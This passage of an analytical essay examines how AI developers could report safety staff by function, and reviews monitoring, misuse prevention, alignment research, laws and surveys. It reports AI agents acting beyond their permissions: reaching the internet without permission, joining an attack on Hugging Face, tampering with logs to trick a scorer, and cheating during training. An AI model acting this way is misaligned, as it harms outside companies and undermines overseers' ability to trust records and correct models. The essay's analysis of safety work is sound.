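Monitoring also requires people to act on what it finds. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed and failed to act on several warnings. In late May, an OpenAI team noticed agents communicating and reaching the internet without permission, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not know how significant that discovery was. As with the Tumbler Ridge shooter's account, some staff had seen signs of danger and the company didn't take the step that might have helped. Investigators who are used to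 connecting scattered evidence could perhaps have done better, but having more of them might have changed nothing without clear rules on who could stop a test, which OpenAI is now writing.

Even excellent monitoring doesn't change a model's tendency to attempt dangerous actions. Closing a fraudster's account removes one person from the service, at least for a while, but stopping one agent leaves every other copy of the model just as likely to try. If a company's agents make 100 dangerous attempts a year and its monitors stop 90, ten succeed. If it then runs ten times as many agents, 100 attempts succeed. To get back to ten, its monitors must miss only one attempt in a hundred, or the model must be a tenth as likely to try.

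A model may also interfere with the monitoring. Greenblatt reports that the agents tried to tamper with logs to trick the scorer. A fraudster using a chatbot from home normally can't reach the developer's records, so enforcement staff can usually trust those records. Staff who monitor an agent inside the company can't assume that their records are reliable.

OpenAI evidently doesn't think monitoring is enough, because it is also training its models to stop safely when a task is impossible, stay within their permissions, and distrust instructions from agents with no authority over them. Teaching models this distrust might also reduce misuse. Some agents had dropped their objections to an attack after another agent told them to go ahead, and a criminal could presumably plant the same kind of message. So the two risks in the invented example are not fully separate, and this time alignment work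 helps prevent misuse.

### The case for defences outside the model

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that nobody can secure a model against misuse by working on the model alone, because whether a request is harmful often depends on context the model usually doesn't have. They made this argument in *AI safety is not a model property*, a March 2024 essay in their newsletter, now called AI as Normal Technology.

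Their main example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email to trick someone into opening a dangerous link. The email may say only that a work deadline is approaching and that the details are on a linked page. Only the page is malicious, and the model that writes the email never sees it. Developers could make the model refuse to write such emails only by making it refuse ordinary ones too.

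The same applies to more serious harms. Most questions someone would ask while making a biological weapon are about general biology, so a model that could never help make one would have to refuse nearly all bioengineering questions. Disinformation doesn't require false statements. Narayanan and Kapoor cite research in which true but misleading information on social media increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false information did. A propagandist could ask an honest model for accurate summaries of news stories and add the misleading context afterwards.

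A developer could try to solve this problem by giving the model more context, such as access to the user's personal information. *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, argues that such access would break the security principle of giving a system no more access than it needs, and that an attacker who tricked the model could steal the information.

They conclude that the main defences must be elsewhere. Email providers can scan for suspicious messages, browsers can block dangerous sites, and suppliers can screen orders for the materials of biological weapons. They restate this position in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), also published by the Knight Institute. They argue that restricting models relies on a single chokepoint, and that freely available models are only months behind the best ones. They would rather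 governments strengthen the many places where an attack could do damage, including schools, hospitals and power grids.

Part of their argument directly supports trust-and-safety work. They think it is far easier to identify malicious users afterwards than to build safety into a model. An analyst can look at hundreds of requests from one account, while the model has to judge each request as it comes. The analyst can also wait for evidence of intent, such as generated text appearing in a disinformation campaign. The threat of losing an account or facing prosecution may also deter some people.

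They see some value in work on models. They accept that training has made models less offensive and biased, and that refusals get in the way of casual abusers. A few kinds of output, such as sexual images of children, are harmful in any context, so a model should refuse to produce them. In 2024 they wrote that their argument also applied to many other failures of AI systems, such as accidents and reward hacking, "though less strongly".

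By 2025 they had extended this argument to misalignment. They wrote that the main defence there was also outside the model, and that better cybersecurity and stronger infrastructure would protect people from a misaligned system as well as from a criminal. They called catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that further research might show the true risk to be zero. In their view, companies will give a system important decisions only after it has behaved well in less important ones, so a system that took its orders too literally would fail long before it could do great damage.

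### How far that case extends to misalignment

Narayanan and Kapoor's point about context is convincing for ordinary misuse, and it gives good reason to doubt that alignment research could replace enforcement. But it gives less support than one might expect for a large safety total at an AI developer, because most of the defenders they want to strengthen work for email providers, hospitals or public agencies and would never appear in a developer's figures.

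Their argument also addresses a different problem from much of alignment research. They mainly criticise training models to refuse harmful requests, which fails because the model doesn't know enough. In the July incident, some agents did know enough. OpenAI quotes the reasoning of one that called the attack "arguably unauthorized" but decided it might still lead to a solution. Others in the same situation refused to take part. Giving the first agent more context would not obviously have helped.

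But context does matter for misaligned models. An attack that is harmless on a practice target becomes a crime on a real company's system, and someone has to notice when an agent moves from one to the other. Ramesh (2026) reports in *When the sandbox won't hold* that Daniel Alabi, an engineer at the University of Illinois, criticized OpenAI on this point soon after the attack. He said the company had judged the model's intent once, at the start of the test, with too little context. He thinks it should reassess whenever an agent gains new abilities during a long task. This is close to Narayanan and Kapoor's preference for judging an account by its whole history.

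*AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a May 2024 reply to their first essay, accepted that some safety measures belong in the wider system or the setting in which people use it, but argued that others make sense in the model. It called blanket rules against either unhelpful. This is probably right, but it doesn't settle how much of each a developer needs.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has called for a minimum share of computing power for safety research. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, its 2025 reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, agrees that monitoring and other controls are an important part of a safety plan while AI systems are close to human ability, partly because they give people time to find better solutions. But the group doubts that these controls would work against systems far more capable than the people controlling them.

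The group compares the difference between misuse prevention and alignment research to the difference between cybersecurity and espionage. Good passwords and spam filters are usually enough against ordinary criminals. An intelligence agency has good computer security too, but it also works hard to make sure its own employees aren't working for the enemy, because no security rule can eliminate that worry. In this analogy, alignment research corresponds to checking the employees' loyalty.

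Whether misuse prevention can stand in for alignment research depends on how capable AI systems become, which today's staff counts can't show. The AI Futures Project accepts that monitoring might work indefinitely if AI systems stay much less intelligent than it expects and rarely act on their own. If they become far more capable than people, a monitoring team could grow every year and still become less effective.

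The July attack partly supports each side. Narayanan and Kapoor expected badly behaved systems to fail their early tests, and this one did, without ever reaching a customer. Hugging Face, a defender outside OpenAI, also noticed the intrusion first and reported it on 16 July, four days before OpenAI connected it to its own agents. But the failed test harmed another company, and Hugging Face's defences hadn't kept the agents out. Developers therefore can't assume that a system will do no harm while it is being tested.

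The career advice organisation 80,000 Hours argues in *'Warning shots' for AI* that events are now bearing out once-theoretical arguments about losing control of AI. It accepts that the incidents so far haven't done significant damage. These incidents are good evidence that a model can harm outsiders while pursuing a goal nobody gave it, but much weaker evidence that a model could cause a catastrophe, the risk that Narayanan and Kapoor called speculative.

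### Where one kind of work can replace the other

The two kinds of work overlap most in detection and response. Some of the imaginary developer's 40 detection engineers could adapt their software to watch the developer's own agents, and some of its investigators could help trace what an agent had done. Doubling these groups might lower the developer's misalignment risk from 4 percent to, say, 3.5 percent, but doubling the staff who write fraud policy or handle appeals would leave it at 4 percent.

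Alignment researchers also benefit from this work. OpenAI's researchers ran monitors over old records and found that cheating had increased during training, and they are using what they learned to design new training. A developer without monitors might not discover its models' misbehaviour until another company reported a break-in, but one with good monitors and no alignment researchers would have detailed records of the misbehaviour and nobody to change how it trains its models.

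Outside this shared area, neither group can do the other's job. Even a perfectly aligned model might write the phishing email, because it can't see the page behind the link, and someone would still have to find and close the sender's other accounts. But enforcement staff have no way to teach a research model to give up on an impossible task, even if they close every one of those accounts.

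## How could developers report these staff so that the total is informative?

A developer could make its safety total informative by publishing a separate number for each kind of work and the rule it used to sort people into those kinds. For example, a second invented developer, with 5,000 employees, plans to double its enforcement analysts and contracted reviewers.

| Group | People now | People after the expansion |
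| --- | --- | --- |
| Alignment researchers | 60 | 60 |
| Safeguards researchers | 40 | 40 |
| Trust-and-safety engineers | 120 | 120 |
| Enforcement analysts | 150 | 300 |
| Usage-policy staff | 30 | 30 |
| Contracted reviewers | 400 | 800 |
| Total | 800 | 1,350 |

Alignment researchers are 1.2 percent of this company's employees. Adding the safeguards researchers brings the share to 2 percent, and counting all 400 employed safety staff brings it to 8 percent. If the company also counts its contracted reviewers as safety staff, the share is 14.8 percent (800 of 5,400 people) when the total workforce includes those reviewers, and 16 percent when the company wrongly leaves them out of that total.

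The expansion raises the total by 69 percent but adds no alignment researchers, so their share falls from 7.5 to 4.4 percent. A reader who sees all six lines can tell which kind of work grew.

### Four ways to decide who counts

The simplest rule is to count everyone on a team whose name includes "safety" or a similar word. The company needs only an organisation chart, and outsiders can piece together a rough one from public profiles. But if this developer keeps its analysts in User Operations, where OpenAI lists one of its safety jobs, a count by team name gives 250 employees, or 5 percent. Moving the analysts into a department called Safeguards would raise the count to 400, or 8 percent, without changing anybody's work.

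An engineer might spend three days a week on a classifier for fraud and two on a classifier for biological weapons. This engineer counts as one safety employee on the Safeguards team but as zero on the payments team. Even when the engineer is counted, the figure doesn't show which danger the work addresses.

Counting each job by its main duty solves the problem of department names, because the analysts are counted whichever department they are in. Someone has to read the job descriptions and assign each job to the line of the report that covers most of its time. But this rule ignores all other duties, so it counts the engineer only under fraud. If all 120 engineers divide their weeks in the same way, a report with separate lines for fraud and biological weapons would show 120 people under fraud and none under biological weapons.

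A company could exploit a count based on each person's main duty. If 120 engineers each moved about half a day a week from work on fraud to work on biological weapons, biological weapons would become their main duty, and the company could announce that it had gone from zero to 120 engineers on the problem. It could get the same result with less effort by rewriting their job descriptions.

Counting by share of working time avoids such jumps. The engineer counts as 0.6 under fraud and 0.4 under biological weapons, and the whole group counts as 72 and 48 full-time equivalents. This method can also count safety work by people whose main job is something else, but it requires timesheets or surveys. If all 5,000 employees spent five minutes a week on a timesheet, that would take more than 400 hours a week, about as much as ten full-time employees work. Surveying a random sample would take much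 less time.

The answers would still be rough estimates. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* says that its figures for non-technical organisations rest on guesses about what fraction of the staff focused on AI safety, and that some of those guesses may be too high. An employer knows more about its staff than an outside surveyor does, but has a motive to round up. If the 4,600 employees outside the safety groups each claimed to spend 5 percent of their time on safety, which would be very hard to disprove, they would add 230 full-time equivalents and raise the developer's share from 8 to 12.6 percent.

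The last rule sorts work by the risk it reduces. To apply it, a developer must list the risks, set a threshold for each, and judge which projects affect which risk. One possible threshold comes from the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which defines a catastrophic risk as a material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage or loss, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

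Under that definition, the engineer's work on biological weapons counts, but the work on fraud would count only if it guarded against a model stealing more than $1 billion in one incident without meaningful human oversight. Much alignment research would qualify, because it bears on whether a model evades control. The investigators who stopped the 2025 espionage campaign might not count, because people approved the main steps of those attacks. A company that adopted a legal definition would therefore have to check that the definition covered the work readers care about.

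A company could game this rule by arguing that fraud finances terrorism and listing its whole fraud team under severe risks. It could also count people more than once. If it lists everyone whose work bears on each risk, all 120 engineers appear under both fraud and biological weapons, and the total exceeds its actual headcount by 120.

| Rule | Data needed | Where the engineer goes | Engineers shown as working on biological weapons |
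| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Team name | Organisation chart | Safety, or nowhere if on another team | Unknown |
| Main duty | Job descriptions | Fraud | 0 |
| Working time | Timesheets or surveys | 0.6 fraud, 0.4 biological weapons | 48 |
| Risk addressed | List of risks and a judgement on each project | Both | 120 |

An employee's main duty is probably the best starting point for a published report, because an auditor can check a job description more easily than an employee's memory of last month. The company could then divide the 120 engineers by working time, since the difference between 0 and 48 is too large to ignore. The risk rule seems more useful for dividing people the company has already counted than for deciding whom to count.

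### What laws and surveys ask for

EU law makes large social platforms publish how many moderators they have in each language, but the main safety rules for AI developers don't appear to require any staff numbers. The closest thing to a request for a breakdown is the voluntary survey used for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index 2024* (2024) and its later editions. The institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, has AI companies graded on safety in the index.

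| Rule or survey | Status | Staff numbers | Split by function |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary | Calls for adequate staff, not a published number | No |
| California's SB 53 | Law | Not required | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | Law, from January 2027 | Not on its list, though the regulator may ask for more | No |
| Future of Life Institute survey, 2024 | Voluntary | Requested for technical staff | Yes, with trust and safety as one example |
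| Future of Life Institute surveys, 2025 and 2026 | Voluntary | Requested for technical safety research teams | Product safety and fundamental research |

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is a guide to complying with the EU's AI Act, which CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes as voluntary. According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, the code requires companies to give the people who manage risk the human, financial and computational resources they need, and access to information and knowledge. That could help a team like OpenAI's Superalignment, whose managers routinely turned down its requests for chips. But a company can provide these resources without telling the public their size.

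The people who manage risk under the code are also a different group from a developer's safety staff, since they include senior management and, where a company has them, internal and external auditors. The code concerns *systemic* risks, so it may have little bearing on even a large number of analysts who deal with ordinary scams.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to write, follow and publish a framework for their most advanced models, according to a bill summary on CalMatters' website. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* adds that developers must have incident reporting, internal governance systems and whistleblower protection. A company could describe its governance in detail, including who can stop a launch, without saying how many people test the model or review its users.

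New York's law is similar, because legislators replaced much of its original text with California's, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million will have to file a disclosure statement naming their main owners, their offices in the state and three contact people.

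Staff numbers aren't on that list. But the statement must contain "all the information required by the office" that will administer the law, so the office could perhaps ask for them without new legislation. Developers must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if its information changes materially. Anthropic's workforce recently grew by about 170 percent in a year, so a two-year-old headcount for the company would be nearly useless.

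The RAISE Act may still discourage the most misleading totals. It bars developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. Large developers face penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Suppose the invented developer announced that 1,350 people were protecting the public from catastrophic AI risks, when 1,100 of them were analysts and contracted reviewers who mostly handled ordinary abuse. It might well face a penalty. If it said only that 1,350 people "work on safety", a prosecutor would have a much weaker case.

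The Future of Life Institute came closest to asking for the right breakdown in its 2024 survey. It asked each company how many full-time technical staff were on its safety team, and told those with several teams to list them separately, giving alignment, trust and safety, and red-teaming (testing by simulated attack) as examples. It also asked what percentage of technical staff worked on a safety team. Counting only technical staff would probably have left out the invented developer's analysts, policy staff and contractors, who are 580 of its 800 people.

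OpenAI declined to share any information, while Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta answered with links to public documents. xAI said it had no safety team yet, "but interviews starting". Only Zhipu AI, the Chinese developer now called Z.ai, supplied numbers. It reported that 5 percent of its technical staff worked on safety and that its Information Security Center had 50 people. Of those 50, one worked on network security, one on compliance and 48 on content security, which meant controlling risks in its models' output.

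That breakdown suggests that nearly all of Zhipu's reported safety staff did work close to trust and safety. But the company also gave 50 as its number of cybersecurity experts in reply to another question. These were probably the same people, even though the breakdown shows only one of them monitoring the network and looking for weaknesses. Defining each line would have made it harder to give the same group as the answer to two different questions.

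In the July edition of its *AI Safety Index* (2025), the Future of Life Institute narrowed its question to teams "focused primarily on technical AI safety research". It asked companies to distinguish product safety, such as jailbreak prevention and classifiers, from more fundamental research, and to count each person once, under their primary team. It no longer listed trust and safety among the examples. At the invented developer, the 100 researchers would clearly count, but it is uncertain whether the 120 engineers would, because they build classifiers and research is not their main work.

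xAI gave the clearest answer to this version. It had three safety engineers, who did both fundamental research and work such as jailbreak prevention, and one person in product safety. This is close to the two or three people that the Washington Post's sources described, which makes both counts more believable. It also exposes a weakness in the question, since three of the four people worked on both sides of the line the institute had drawn.

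The largest developers still withhold headcounts. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), OpenAI listed eight safety teams and projects, including preparedness and interpretability. Anthropic named its alignment, interpretability, red-team and safeguards groups, and Meta also named teams. None of the three said how many people these groups employ, so OpenAI's eight teams and projects could involve 40 people or 400. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that five of the nine companies completed the index's survey. xAI was among the four that did not respond.

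Z.ai gave a number in three of the four editions and declined to give one in the other. Its numbers illustrate why definitions matter. Its December 2025 number comes from that month's edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025).

| Edition | Z.ai's reply | Who is included |
| --- | --- | --- |
| December 2024 | 50 | Information Security Center, mostly content security |
| July 2025 | "Company confidential" | Not given |
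| December 2025 | 20 to 30 | Evaluation, safety and post-training teams |
| July 2026 | "10+" | Safety Center, for product safety |

Each of these numbers covers different teams, so they don't show whether Z.ai cut its safety staff, expanded it or kept it the same size. The December 2025 number includes post-training (the later stages of training a model), where many staff presumably work on making the model more capable. "10+" could also mean 11 people or 40. Someone who graphed these numbers might conclude that Z.ai had cut its safety staff by as much as 80 percent. A one-sentence definition, kept the same from year to year, would have been enough to show what happened.

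### The companies' objections

Anthropic and Google DeepMind responded to Olson's estimate by saying that people across their companies contribute to safety. Developers could report that work on a separate line. If 500 of the invented developer's product engineers spend a tenth of their time on safety, the developer could report 50 full-time equivalents under "safety work by staff with other main duties" and explain how it surveyed them. The employed total would rise from 400 to 450, or 9 percent of employees, and a reader who distrusted the survey could subtract the 50.

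An extra line would still leave it unclear what counts as safety work. Training a model on people's ratings of its answers can make it both safer and more useful, so two honest managers might classify the same work differently. The company would have to give examples of what it includes and what it leaves out. Critics could then object to a particular choice, such as counting all training of this kind, without guessing what the company had done.

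Confidentiality is a weaker objection than it may seem. Zhipu called its staffing confidential in July 2025, but the Future of Life Institute had published the company's own figure of 50 seven months earlier. Anthropic's prospectus gives the size of its whole workforce. Detailed figures could still do harm, since a criminal might take advantage of knowing that only three investigators work at night, and a competitor might infer a new research project from a sudden rise in one small team. Totals for six broad categories would reveal little of this, particularly if the company published them a few months late.

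The RAISE Act has a sensible procedure for handling sensitive information, which a company could voluntarily apply to any staff numbers that remain sensitive. Under the Act, developers may remove trade secrets, and details that would endanger security or public safety, from the documents they have to publish. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years.

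A developer could also publish ranges, but these would have to be narrow. With a range of 50 to 99, an alignment team could shrink from 99 people to 50 without changing the published figure.

Companies could also object that publishing the numbers would reward those that relabel jobs. Suppose the invented developer renames 200 customer-support workers "user safety specialists" without changing their work. Its employed safety staff would rise from 400 to 600, or from 8 to 12 percent of employees. Separate lines would limit the distortion, because the 200 would appear under enforcement and the alignment figure would stay at 60. The enforcement figure would still be badly inflated.

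Separate lines don't stop a company from relabelling staff within research. If the company calls 30 of its capability researchers alignment researchers, the alignment line rises from 60 to 90. The company could make this visible by reporting how each line changed over the year. For example, the alignment line might start at 60, gain 5 people through hiring and 30 through reclassification, lose 3 who left, and end at 92. Readers would then know to ask about the 30 reclassified staff. An auditor could compare their old job descriptions with the new ones, but would have to look at the research itself to tell whether anyone's work had changed.

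Accurate headcounts can still mislead when software replaces people. If better classifiers took over the work of 200 contracted reviewers, this developer's total would fall from 800 to 600. Reporting each group separately would show that only the number of contracted reviewers had fallen. Readers would still need other evidence, such as tests of how much abuse the new system misses, to know whether users were as well protected as before.
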